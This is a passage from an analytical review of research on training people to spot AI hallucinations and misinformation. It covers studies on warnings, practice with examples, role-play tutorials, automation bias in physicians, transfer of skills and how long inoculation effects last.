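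The difference from Nahar and colleagues' results is probably due partly to how well participants could already tell true from false. Nahar's participants could somewhat distinguish true answers from hallucinations, and a warning may have led them to use that ability more. The Canadian participants were barely better than chance at judging the news items, with an average d-prime of 0.15. If people cannot tell which items are false, becoming more alert can only make them doubt more of both the true and the false ones. The students in Puppart and Aru's study also rejected more of ChatGPT's correct answers after training, without catching significantly more wrong ones.

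Researchers could test this explanation by giving the same warning to people with different levels of knowledge and showing them a mix of true answers and real hallucinations. A tax lawyer might catch more errors in answers about tax, but reject more answers about medicine, both true and false. A second test could let participants look things up. If the warning then helped the lawyer with medicine too, she would have needed a way to check the answers more than expertise.

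## Does practice on hallucinated examples improve detection?

In most of the experiments on warnings, participants only read or watched something before the test, although the sunscreen study added an activity. With practice, learners check AI answers themselves and make their mistakes before those mistakes have consequences.

Practice can include seeing false answers, seeing them refuted, getting feedback on one's own judgements, and looking things up. To isolate the effect of any one of these, a study must compare groups that differ only in that one, but most lessons mix several. Some studies used answers that a chatbot really gave, so their evidence is fairly direct. Others used news articles, sales pitches or deliberate errors.

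### Exposure alone

*Eroding the Truth-Default* makes the boldest case for exposure. On the JudgeGPT platform, 154 people gave 918 ratings of news texts, about six each, using one slider for legitimacy and another for human or machine authorship. The average authorship rating fell early in a session, then levelled off. The paper interprets this as a sign that participants were learning to detect AI text.

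The ratings do not support that interpretation. The scale runs from 0 (definitely human) to 1 (definitely machine), so a falling average means participants judged the texts to be more human. That would be an improvement only if more of the later texts were human, which the paper does not show. Overall, participants rated human and machine texts about the same. Their ratings on the other slider also fell later in the session, which the paper suggests could reflect fatigue or growing skepticism. But lower scores on that slider mean participants judged the texts to be more legitimate, which does not fit growing skepticism.

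The study had no control group. The paper's conclusion mentions immediate feedback, but the task description mentions only ratings, so it is unclear whether participants ever learned which texts were false. People who said they were familiar with fake news judged the source of a text more accurately (r = 0.35), but this may only mean that people who are good at the task take more interest in the subject. The paper also cites a larger analysis by the same researchers in which people became worse at spotting fake news during sustained exposure. JudgeGPT therefore cannot show that exposure improves detection. Recognising machine-written text would also be little help to chatbot users, who already know that a machine wrote the answer.

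### Learning from selected errors

Some earlier researchers chose the examples carefully and told learners the right answers. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) had people either answer questions about short passages or hand the questions to an AI without seeing its answers. The questions covered 11 topics, such as music and soccer, and the simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others.

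An algorithm selected nine teaching examples by repeatedly adding the one that would most improve people's decisions, assuming they would apply what they learned from it to similar questions. For each example, learners first answered the question or handed it to the AI, then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. They also saw two contrasting questions that marked where the AI's reliability changed, and wrote themselves a rule about when to trust it. This training combined exposure with feedback, but it did not teach people to check an answer.

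The 50 people who received this training scored 58.2 out of 100 on average, compared with 57.6 for 50 people without training. The score measures how closely an answer's words match the correct one. The trained group did better on questions they answered themselves, 67.6 against 57.6, but worse on those they handed over to the AI, 50.7 against 57.8. The untrained group could see the AI's answers during the test, so the comparison may understate the benefit of the training.

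Only 25 of the 50 trained people wrote down the right lessons. Those 25 scored 62.8 and the other 25 scored 53.5, but careful workers may have done better at both writing lessons and answering questions. Half the learners missed the pattern even though the AI always failed on the same topics, which is about as easy a pattern to learn as an AI can have. That is discouraging, because real hallucinations are more scattered.

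Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, therefore stopped expecting learners to work out the rules themselves. Their algorithm found groups of cases in which people relied on an AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group in words. The researchers taught people these rules and tested them with real AI models.

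In the first task, participants decided whether a blurred road photo contained a traffic light. With AI advice, they were right 77.2% of the time without training and 82.6% after training, a significant improvement. They also chose to use the AI's answer more often after training, in 25.5% of cases compared with 16.5%, so the training did not work by making them distrust the AI. The particular rules may not have mattered, because a simpler version of the training, with cases selected by another method, produced 80.4% accuracy, and the gap between the two versions could easily be chance.

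The second task was closer to spotting hallucinations. Participants answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects after seeing an answer and a one-sentence explanation from GPT-3.5. They got 74.4% right with training and 75.0% without it. The published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −5 to +4 percentage points for the difference, so this training probably had no large benefit.

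Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the explanations often already showed that GPT-3.5 was unsure, which left less for the training to add. They also point out that the model knew much more than the participants, who answered 52.8% of the questions correctly on their own, compared with 72.9% for GPT-3.5. Someone who learns that a model is weak in a subject still needs a way to find the right answer. The rules told participants when to use or ignore the AI, but not how to check its answers.

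### A lesson that begins with a mistake

*I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, describes a lesson that included checking. They taught it in June 2025 to high-school students on a three-week summer course about AI, and 19 of the students agreed to take part in the study. All 19 already knew that language models can produce false information, but few could say how or when this happens.

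The session lasted two and a half hours and began with two ten-minute tasks that the researchers had designed to elicit hallucinations. In one, students answered four questions about current events, such as whether Beyoncé had come to Chicago on her latest tour. The training data of the models provided ended before the tour, so it did not include the answer. In the other, students had to find ten links to support one side of a debate about influencers. For both tasks, they could use the chatbot, a search engine or any other tool.

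The teachers then explained why these errors occur. Students tried to find out where different models' knowledge ended, and learned to use models that search the web and to compare answers with other sources. Afterwards they repeated both tasks with new questions. The researchers recorded what students did in the chatbot's window and relied on their written reflections for what they did elsewhere.

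| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Could describe errors caused by outdated knowledge | 1 of 19 | 16 of 19 |
| Accepted an unchecked AI answer about current events | 8 of 19 | 1 of 19 |
| Answered every current-events question correctly | 10 of 19 | 18 of 19 |
| Could describe how models come to invent citations | 3 of 19 | 18 of 19 |
| Submitted at least one non-existent citation | 7 of 19 | 4 of 19 |

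The paper's discussion gives the number of students who accepted an unchecked answer before the lesson as nine instead of eight, but the change is large either way. The improvement in citations was small. After the lesson, four students stopped submitting non-existent sources, three continued and one started, which could easily happen by chance. Nearly all the students could now explain why models invent citations, so a lack of understanding is not the main reason some still submitted fake ones.

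Li and colleagues offer two main explanations for the difference between the tasks. The first is effort, since typing a question into a search engine is about as easy as typing it into a chatbot, whereas checking ten links is tedious. The second is feedback, since the class went over the answers to the current-events questions, but students did not find out straight away whether their links worked. Four students said they had switched to a search engine because the chatbot had misled them the first time.

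These comments fit Komissarov's view that people need to experience an AI failure, and make feedback the most promising part of the lesson. But the tasks differed in both effort and feedback, so the study cannot separate their effects. A teacher could test the effect of feedback by showing half of a class which of their links were dead and then giving everyone a second citation task.

The study had no control group, so it also cannot show that the lesson caused the improvement on current events. The first task and its corrections might have produced the improvement without the explanations that followed. Students may have checked more because they had just spent hours on the subject with their teachers watching. The second set of questions may have been easier, and it contained only two. If all the questions were true-or-false, a student who guessed would have a one in four chance of a perfect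 score on two questions, but only one in sixteen on four.

The current-events result also reflects which tool students chose more than how well they spotted errors. Before the lesson, students went straight to the provided chatbot for 42% of the questions, compared with 16% afterwards. Looking up the news elsewhere is sensible when a model's knowledge is out of date, but a student who never asks the chatbot gets no practice judging its answers. When students did ask it before the lesson, they checked 6 of the 10 answers that mentioned its limits or recommended another source, compared with 3 of the 16 that had no such caveat.

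### Practising with prompts and answers

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who did not. All were aged 13 to 15 and went to the same French middle school.

The workshop explained how language models produce text and why a fluent answer may be wrong or incomplete. The class discussed common problems in AI answers, then worked in small groups on tasks that each came with a prompt to type into the chatbot. Pupils predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it and judged the answer. If the answer fell short, they revised the prompt or continued the conversation. This gave them exposure to AI answers and practice in evaluating them, with some feedback from seeing whether their predictions were right.

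Two days later, all the pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace. Without telling the pupils, the researchers had left important information out of half the prompts, so the chatbot was likely to give a generic or incomplete answer.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted incomplete prompts | 66.7% | 51.5% |
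| Accepted complete prompts | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| D-prime for telling the prompts apart | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Average final score out of 20 | 10.29 | 11.38 |

The workshop group accepted significantly fewer incomplete prompts and about as many complete ones. This is weaker evidence of better judgement than it appears, because the difference in d-prime was not significant (p = .150), and neither was a direct test of whether the workshop's effect depended on the type of prompt (p = .228). The workshop may have made pupils somewhat more likely to reject any suggestion, as general distrust would.

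The follow-up questions are stronger evidence that pupils changed how they worked. The difference was large, and among workshop pupils, those who asked more follow-up questions also tended to write better answers. Workshop pupils were also better at replacing prompts that were already complete. Pupils without the workshop scored 4.29 points lower on average when they rejected a complete prompt than when they accepted one, while workshop pupils scored 1.61 points higher when they rejected one. Training that only encouraged pupils to reject suggestions would not have given them this skill.

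Pupils also judged whether the chatbot's answers were correct, which is the closest the study came to measuring detection. Workshop pupils' judgements depended more on whether the prompt had been complete, and Clerc and colleagues conclude that these judgements were more accurate. But the researchers did not collect the conversations, to protect the pupils' privacy, so they could not check each judgement against the answer the pupil had seen. Instead, they used the type of prompt to indicate how good an answer was likely to be.

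The researchers assigned whole classes according to their timetables, so the groups may have differed from the start, for example in their knowledge of science. They also had to exclude 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Workshop pupils had to turn up twice to be counted and the others only once, so the workshop group may have been more diligent. The gain of about one point in the final score is small enough for such differences to explain it.

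The workshop did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources or measure whether they did. A pupil could follow all its advice, ask a good follow-up question and still receive a second false answer. The study is evidence that practice in questioning a chatbot changes how pupils use it in the short term, but it does not show whether they would catch an invented date or citation.

### Playing the part of the model

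Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested role-play as another kind of practice in *Train Yourself as an LLM*. They randomly assigned adults in the United States to an interactive role-play tutorial called LLMimic or an 11-minute video on the history of AI. The final analysis included 274 people.

In LLMimic, players act as a language model in training. They predict the next word in a text, then imitate sample answers, and finally choose the better of two acceptable responses. A wrong choice worsens their score. A short explanation follows each question, and one of these explains what a hallucination is. The tutorial also includes examples of stereotypes and manipulation, and asks players to produce persuasive messages about losing weight. As in *Bad News*, players learn about misleading content partly by producing it.

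Each participant then talked to an AI agent that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money for no stated cause, or recommended hotels while giving some more prominence than others. LLMimic players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than people who had watched the video. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 65% lower odds, so the true effect could be tiny or large. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups.

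This evidence is about persuasion by AI, and participants did not have to spot hallucinations. Greater resistance also doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, since the share of people persuaded fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal, which the researchers classed as ethical. Among people who paid, LLMimic players gave more on average to the charity than the video group did ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the agent with no stated cause ($43.18 against $60.82). This might mean they could tell the two requests apart, but the averages exclude everyone who refused to pay.

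Random assignment allows Fan and colleagues to attribute the effect to the tutorial as a whole. But LLMimic differed from the video in its content, its feedback and how active people had to be, and any of these could have produced the effect. A useful next step would be to give both groups a mixture of true and false chatbot answers. The Estonian trial gave students such a mixture after they had read about labelled errors, but they had not practised on any themselves.

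### Trained physicians and planted errors

Much longer training can still leave people vulnerable. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. The training had to include hands-on practice, according to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry.

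The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. They could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to the registry entry, these errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

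Physicians given unchanged advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For choosing the most likely diagnosis, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered scores on the other cases by about 28 points for reasoning and 37 points for choosing the diagnosis.

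Both groups in this trial had received the training, so the comparison measures how much flawed advice harms trained physicians. Untrained physicians might have lost twice as many points, or no more than these did, so the trial can't show whether any part of the training helped. It does show that 20 hours of instruction did not reliably protect physicians from errors in their own field, even though they were free to ignore the advice.

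*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial, with 72 physicians, of cues displayed alongside ChatGPT's recommendations. All of them had also received AI training, so this trial cannot show what the training contributed either.

To find out, researchers would have to give the same flawed and sound advice to more physicians, including some who had not yet taken the course. A trial would need about 85 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the average for classic inoculation (d = 0.43). It would need about 340 per group to detect an effect half that size, which is plausible when two versions of a course differ only in whether they include feedback.

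## Does training carry over to other topics and other kinds of error?

A larger trial could show whether a lesson works on the errors it covers, but not whether the skill carries over to others.

Suppose a nurse learns about hallucinations from an AI answer that cites a nonexistent trial of a blood-pressure drug. She opens the journal at the stated volume and page and finds an unrelated article. If she later uses the same lookup to catch a made-up article cited in an answer about another drug, her skill has carried over to a new claim.

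Then she asks the AI about her employment contract, and it cites a court ruling that doesn't exist. To catch the error, she has to transfer her skill to a new subject. The type of error is the same, but she must work out where to look up rulings and how to read a legal citation.

Transfer to a new type of error is harder. Suppose someone has learned to spot made-up citations by looking them up. If the AI states a wrong dose without citing anything, she has nothing to look up. If it cites a real article that doesn't support its claim, she will find the article and may trust the false claim more.

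The few relevant tests with language models mostly cover new claims. The other evidence is indirect and comes from research on persuasion, trivia and simulated AI.

### New arguments and untreated beliefs

In classic inoculation, the closest thing to a new claim is a new argument against the same belief. In another 1961 experiment, Papageorgis and McGuire tested whether refuting some arguments against a belief would also protect it from different ones. If it didn't, a persuader could get round the defence by choosing another argument.

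Their abstract, quoted in the Center for Public Interest Communications' *Inoculation and Prebunking* (2021), reports that inoculation directly strengthened the beliefs and substantially reduced the effect of a later attack. According to Komissarov, the 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains also found resistance to arguments that the inoculation had not addressed.

Protection can also spread to other beliefs. In an experiment with 120 young adults, inoculation against pressure to have unprotected sex protected their attitudes to binge drinking, which the treatment did not cover. In another experiment, with 118 people, researchers used an inoculation message about one topic and then attacked participants' attitudes on three related topics. Inoculated participants felt more threat, thought of more counterarguments and changed their attitudes less. Researchers use the term "umbrella protection"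 for both resistance to new arguments and protection of untreated beliefs, so the evidence for either can seem stronger than it is.

In all these experiments, people were defending views they already held. A young adult already wary of binge drinking counts as resistant if she keeps that view when someone argues against it, even if she does so by ignoring every argument, good or bad. The nurse has no view about the court ruling to defend, and ignoring arguments would not help her find out whether the ruling exists.

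These results suggest that wariness can spread to related topics, but they do not show that the ability to spot errors does too. The technique-based videos are closer to the training people would need to spot hallucinations, but they taught viewers to recognize techniques that are visible in the wording.

### What a wary reader can do without knowledge

Suppose an AI answer about kidney disease has ten sentences, and one gives the wrong threshold for a blood test. A reader who knows nothing about kidneys may suspect an error, but every sentence looks equally plausible to her. If she rejects one at random, she has a 10% chance of picking the false one. If she rejects the whole answer, she also rejects nine true sentences. As she becomes more suspicious, her hit rate and false-alarm rate rise together, so her d-prime stays at zero.

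A kidney specialist might immediately notice a wrong threshold in his own field but miss a wrong deadline in tenancy law. Training can make him equally careful in both subjects, but he will still know less about tenancy law.

Looking things up can partly make up for missing knowledge, since the steps for checking a citation against the record are much the same for a medical article and a court ruling. Checking whether the article supports the AI's claim takes more expertise. For example, an AI might cite a real, well-conducted trial of a drug in adults to justify a dose for children, and a reader needs some medical knowledge to see why the trial does not justify it. Training in lookups should therefore carry over best to errors that a simple comparison can reveal.

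### Knowledge that people do not use

People can also accept a false statement when they know the right answer. The AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, for instance, did worse with planted errors that the researchers had expected them to identify. One possible explanation is the illusory truth effect, in which people find a statement more believable because they have seen it before. Repeated statements are easier to process, and people may mistake that ease for a sign of truth. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) analysed 182 studies of the effect, with 31,184 participants.

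In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made statements seem truer even when participants already had the relevant knowledge. Researchers had generally assumed that knowledge limits this effect, so that repeating "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" would not convince anyone who knew better.

They then compared two explanations. In one, people first react to how easy a statement is to process and search their memory only if this does not settle the matter. In the other, they search their memory first. Let F be the probability that ease alone would lead a person to answer "true", K the probability that she retrieves the relevant knowledge, and G the probability that she guesses "true" when she has nothing else to go on. The probability that she accepts a false statement is then:

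Ease first: F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

Knowledge first: (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]

Suppose she can retrieve the right answer 80% of the time, F is 0.3 and G is 0.5. She accepts 37% of false statements if she relies on ease first, but only 13% if she checks her knowledge first. If repetition raises F to 0.4, the figures rise to 46% and 14%. Knowledge protects her much less in the ease-first model because she often answers without consulting it.

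Fazio and colleagues found that the ease-first model fitted their data better. *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this conclusion because different combinations of values in their knowledge-first model could produce the same predictions, so the data could not determine which values were right. The model also assumed that a false statement brings the relevant knowledge to mind as easily as a true one does. With a revised model, the two explanations fitted about equally well across seven earlier data sets.

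In the first of the paper's two new experiments, 198 people rated how interesting 60 statements were, then judged whether those and 60 new ones were true. Repetition increased belief in clearly implausible falsehoods (d = 0.17), but somewhat less than in plausible ones (d = 0.25). The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, but the ease-first model did not.

In the second experiment, 126 students read a hint before each statement. Before judging whether a helicopter is an aircraft without an engine, for instance, they might read that helicopters need fuel but gliders do not. Students distinguished true from false statements much better after a relevant hint than after an irrelevant one. But repetition affected their judgements about as much after either kind of hint, even though the knowledge-first model again fitted better.

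The dispute is mainly about which process comes first, and people can make mistakes either way. Udry and Barber (2024) likewise conclude in *The illusory truth effect* that repetition increases belief even in claims that contradict what people know. Hints that brought the relevant fact to mind helped, but they nearly gave the answer away. A trainer cannot prepare such a hint for an error that a model has not yet made. She could teach users to write down what they already know before reading the AI's answer, though this is untested.

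More motivation may not be enough. *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect* found that a motivational cue did not reduce the effect of repetition, even when participants had the relevant knowledge. This may be a problem for inoculation, which relies on threat to motivate people. But the cue may have been weak, since paying people did improve their judgement of news.

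All these experiments used repeated claims, whereas a user may see a hallucination only once. Fluent wording could have an effect similar to repetition by making an answer easy to process, but applying the findings to chatbots requires assuming that it does.

### Telling people where an AI tends to fail

A trainer can tell people which answers are most likely to be wrong instead of making them generally wary. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this with 225 people. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, some received advice from a simulated AI, and some received that advice along with descriptions of the AI's weaknesses.

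Each participant judged 30 items. The AI was wrong on one of 20 ordinary items, but on three of five items in one weak group and four of five in the other. The researchers told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on 73% of these items. When an item belonged to a weak group, participants in the description condition saw a message saying, for example, that the AI was 20% accurate for this type of item.

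| Task | The AI's weak groups | Overall accuracy with descriptions, compared with no AI | Accuracy on weak groups with descriptions, compared with AI advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | Higher | No significant difference |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference | No significant difference |
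| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | Higher | Higher for woodpeckers only |

These results are more mixed than the summary by Blanchard and colleagues, which reports benefits in all three domains. Overall accuracy improved in two tasks, and only compared with people who had no AI. The descriptions did not significantly improve overall accuracy over AI advice alone in any task. Each group had only about 23 people after exclusions, so comparing two groups could reliably detect only a large benefit, of roughly d = 0.8.

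The descriptions helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People without AI could tell the two kinds apart fairly well, but people given only the AI's advice did significantly worse. The descriptions removed this disadvantage, apparently because they encouraged people to use their own judgement where the AI was weak.

Participants had less relevant knowledge when they judged hotel reviews. Without AI they were right only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people who knew the AI was probably wrong still did not know whether to override it. Yet there were only two possible answers, so if the AI was right 20% of the time, choosing the opposite would have been right 80% of the time. Participants evidently did not do this consistently. Users of a language model can rarely do it at all, because knowing that a date is wrong does not tell them the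 right one.

People were already about 90% accurate on satellite images without help and often noticed the AI's errors themselves. Descriptions may therefore help most when people know enough to correct an error but would otherwise defer to the AI. This fits Spearing and colleagues' suggestion that warnings about a source work best for people with moderate knowledge.

The descriptions also seemed to make people rely more on the AI for the ordinary items, where it was usually right, although the increase was not significant in the bird task. Cabrera and colleagues, who had not expected the increase, suggest that people found the AI more dependable once they knew that most of its errors fell into particular groups. Training that names specific weaknesses might therefore avoid some of the general distrust that broad warnings can cause.

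This study did not test transfer, because the descriptions appeared beside the items they applied to. But one participant in the bird task, who had received no descriptions, noticed a more general pattern and wrote that the AI was good at recognising the main class of bird but might get the subclass wrong. Someone who learned this rule could apply it to two similar gulls, whereas a warning about woodpeckers would not cover them. A lesson on hallucinations could likewise teach the general rule that a model is more likely to invent rare, arbitrary details, with a fabricated citation as an example.

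### What tests with language models have covered

The classroom studies provide some evidence about whether training carries over to new claims. Li and colleagues tested learners on new questions, as did Clerc and colleagues. The students in the Li study improved mainly on current events. Neither study tested whether people taught to spot one type of error could spot a type they had not been taught.

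Komissarov expects skills learned from AI failures to transfer to new situations. Students in his course sort tasks by how risky it would be to leave them to AI. For example, a birthday poem is low-risk and a clause in a legal contract is high-risk. Students could sort tasks this way in a subject they had never studied, because they would need to judge the consequences of an error rather than spot one. He acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the short formats used against misinformation are enough for AI errors, and suspects that people may need longer experience.

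No study in the review by Blanchard and colleagues varied the category of content. Researchers studying medical answers, for instance, used only medical answers. If participants checked them carefully, the reason might be the medical subject, the instructions, or being in an experiment. A study would need to give the same people both high-risk and low-risk content to tell these explanations apart.

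A test of transfer could train people only on fabricated medical citations, then give them true and false items of four kinds: medical citations, legal citations, medical doses and legal deadlines. If trained people had a higher d-prime than an untrained group for both kinds of citation but not for doses or deadlines, they would have learned a check that works across subjects but only for one type of error. If they had a higher d-prime for medical citations and doses but not for the legal items, they would have learned something specific to medicine. If they only rejected more items of all four kinds, both true and false, the training would have made them more suspicious without improving detection.

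Such a test might also change how researchers interpret a disappointing result. Puppart and Aru's training text corrected a factual error about a statesman, but their test used mathematics puzzles, so the trial could not have detected whether people got better at checking biographical facts.

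## How long does protection last?

Someone who learns to check citations may not encounter a false one until months later, so whether the training helps depends on how well they remember it as well as on how good it was. Nearly all the evidence on how long protection lasts comes from research on human-written misleading messages, because trials with AI output have mostly tested people on the day of training.

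### Does resistance need time to build?

McGuire thought that inoculated people keep coming up with new arguments for their belief after the lesson. If so, resistance should be higher after a few days than after a few minutes, and a test right after training would understate the training's value.

Later researchers found little sign of this. In one experiment, the number of counterarguments people produced did not grow in the days after an inoculation message. Another, with 230 people, left two, four or six weeks between the message and the attack. Resistance was weaker after longer gaps, although a second inoculation message seemed to slow the loss. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) write in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* that there is little evidence that an initial delay helps and that resistance may start to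 fade about two weeks after treatment, citing the meta-analysis by Banas and Rains.

### The *Bad News* game after two and three months

*Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, followed players of *Bad News* for longer and compared them with people who had played Tetris. In the first experiment, 151 people rated headlines at regular intervals, and the game's effect on ratings of false headlines remained stable for at least three months. The second experiment, with 194 people, left out the regular tests, and after two months the effect had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant.

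The tests may explain the difference. A player who rates a headline has to recall the techniques from the game and look for them, so every test is also practice. Psychologists call this the testing effect, because people remember material better when they have to recall it than when they only review it. The Tetris players had no lesson to practise, so repeated tests would have helped them less. A third experiment, with 170 people, ruled out the simpler explanation that players had memorised their earlier answers.

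The first two experiments had different participants, so comparing them is not a randomised test of the effect of testing. But *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest* (Capewell, Maertens and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in two further studies of a video and a game, with 503 and 673 people. Repeatedly testing the same people therefore measures the combined effect of the lesson and the tests. The two-month result is the better guide for someone who plays once and never takes a quiz.

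### Text, game and video over a month

The 2025 paper by Maertens and colleagues reports five experiments with 11,759 participants in the United States. In several of the experiments, the researchers tested different people at each delay so that early tests would not serve as practice for later ones.

In the text experiment, people read an inoculation message and then, either immediately or about 8 or 29 days later, a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about human-caused warming. They then estimated what percentage of climate scientists accept that humans are causing it. The petition alone lowered the average estimate from 84.3% to 79.5%, but when people read the inoculation immediately before it, the estimate rose from 84.7% to 92.1%. Protection against the petition would not by itself raise estimates above their starting point, but the treatment also included a message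 about the scientific consensus. Part of the lasting effect may therefore have been memory of that consensus.

In the game experiment, people played *Bad News* and rated how reliable misleading posts were. The analysis left out true posts, so the results could reflect either better judgement or general distrust. In the three video experiments, participants rated how manipulative posts were, and some of the posts were neutral, so the ratings did measure how well people could tell manipulative posts from neutral ones. The table gives Cohen's d for the text, game and last video experiments, each compared with an untreated group.

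| Training | Straight after | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| 30-second video | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text lost about half its effect in the first eight days. If it had kept halving at that pace, only about 0.07 would have been left after 29 days, but the estimate was 0.28. The loss evidently slows, much as ordinary forgetting does. A test on the day of the lesson may therefore greatly overstate the lasting effect, while a test after a week may come fairly close to the result after a month.

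The game's effect seems to fade faster than the text's, but the evidence is weak. Dropouts left about 135 people per group instead of the planned 220. The confidence interval for the game's effect after nine days runs from just below zero to 0.50, so the game may have lost anywhere from about a third of its effect to all of it. The three kinds of training also had different outcome measures, so the table can't show which format is best.

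The paper is inconsistent about how long the video's effect lasts. Its abstract says that video training can remain effective for a month, but its discussion says that the effects of games and videos lost significance within two weeks without a booster. The month-long result comes from the last experiment, in which everyone rated posts straight after the first video. The researchers count such a quiz as a kind of booster, so the 0.23 in the table is the effect of a video and a quiz together.

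Between 47% and 60% of participants in these three experiments did not return for the test a month later. Dropout was similar across groups, so the comparisons are reasonably fair. But the people who came back were probably more conscientious than those who didn't, and they may have remembered more.

### Is forgetting the cause?

Protection may fade because people forget what they learned, or because they remember it but no longer feel threatened enough to use it. Maertens and colleagues measured memory with a 12-question test on the content of the training. To measure motivation, they asked people how strongly they agreed with statements, for example that thinking about misinformation motivated them to resist it.

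People who remembered more of the training generally resisted misinformation better. Motivation mattered less, and in the game experiment it had no significant direct effect on ratings, although more motivated people remembered more. These are correlations. Careful people may remember the training better and also judge posts better, without one causing the other. Experiments that try to strengthen memory and motivation separately are better evidence, and the booster experiments partly did this.

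In the text experiment, the booster repeated the same message after about eight days. Three weeks later, people who had read it twice remembered much more of it than people who had read it once (d = 0.74), but they were no more motivated. Their resistance was higher, at 0.48 compared with 0.28, though this difference was not significant (p = .085). Some of the difference may be due to recency, because they had last read the message 21 days before the test instead of 29. A group that read the message only on day eight would have shown how much recency contributed.

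The game's booster was a five-minute chapter in which players practised three techniques of their choice. It clearly improved memory compared with playing once (d = 0.54), but the game had no significant effect on ratings of misleading posts after 29 days, with or without the booster. The paper's discussion lists this booster among the effective ones, but the results support that only for memory.

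For the video, the researchers compared three boosters, which participants watched about nine days after the first video. One repeated the original video. The threat booster had emotional music and warned of manipulation but did not explain how manipulation works. The memory booster explained again how to spot manipulative emotional language but left out the music and the warning.

| Second video | Effect on discrimination after 29 days (d) | Change in memory compared with no booster (d) |
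|---|---|---|
| No booster | 0.23 | – |
| Threat booster | 0.26 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Original video again | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Memory booster | 0.44 | 0.27 |

Only the memory booster made a clear difference. Going by the published figures, its advantage over no booster is about three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. People who had watched the booster were better at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones than people tested straight after the first video.

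This fits the idea that protection fades because people forget the lesson. However, repeating the original video improved memory at least as much as the memory booster did, yet barely changed people's judgements. A fresh explanation may be more useful than a familiar one, or the short memory test may have missed what mattered. The threat booster did not make people more motivated (d = 0.02), so its failure does not show that motivation is unimportant. Forgetting is the best-supported cause of the loss, but people can remember what a lesson said without being able to apply it.

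### Feedback after the game

A quiz may work better if people find out which answers they got wrong. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) tested this with *Bad News* in two randomised experiments. In the first, 191 people rated 12 posts, played the game and rated 12 new posts. Half of them learned after each new post whether it was real, whether their rating was right and which manipulation technique, if any, it used. A week later everyone rated the original 12 posts again, without feedback.

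People who had only played the game rated false posts slightly lower than before (by 0.14 standard deviations) and real posts about the same. Feedback lowered the ratings of false posts by a further 0.56 standard deviations and raised those of real posts by 1.03. If feedback had just made people more distrustful, both ratings would have fallen. The game alone often makes players doubt real news too, and the feedback exercise seems to correct that, probably because it penalises unwarranted doubt as well as unwarranted belief.

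Part of the gain may reflect how people used the rating scale. In the first experiment, people received praise only for extreme ratings, which taught them to give a false post a 1 or 2 and a real one a 6 or 7. In the second experiment, with 312 people in Britain, one group was told only whether each answer was right or wrong. A week later this group still did better than people without feedback, by 0.35 standard deviations for false posts and 0.47 for real ones. People who also had to name the manipulation technique did no better than those who got only the simple feedback, and they did significantly worse on false posts.

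The evidence on durability is preliminary, as Leder and colleagues say. A single delayed test can't show whether a larger benefit after a week comes from slower forgetting or from a larger benefit at the start. Each set had only three real posts. Everyone played the game, so the experiments can't show whether feedback would work just as well without it. That would matter for hallucinations because a set of AI answers with corrections is much easier to prepare than a game.

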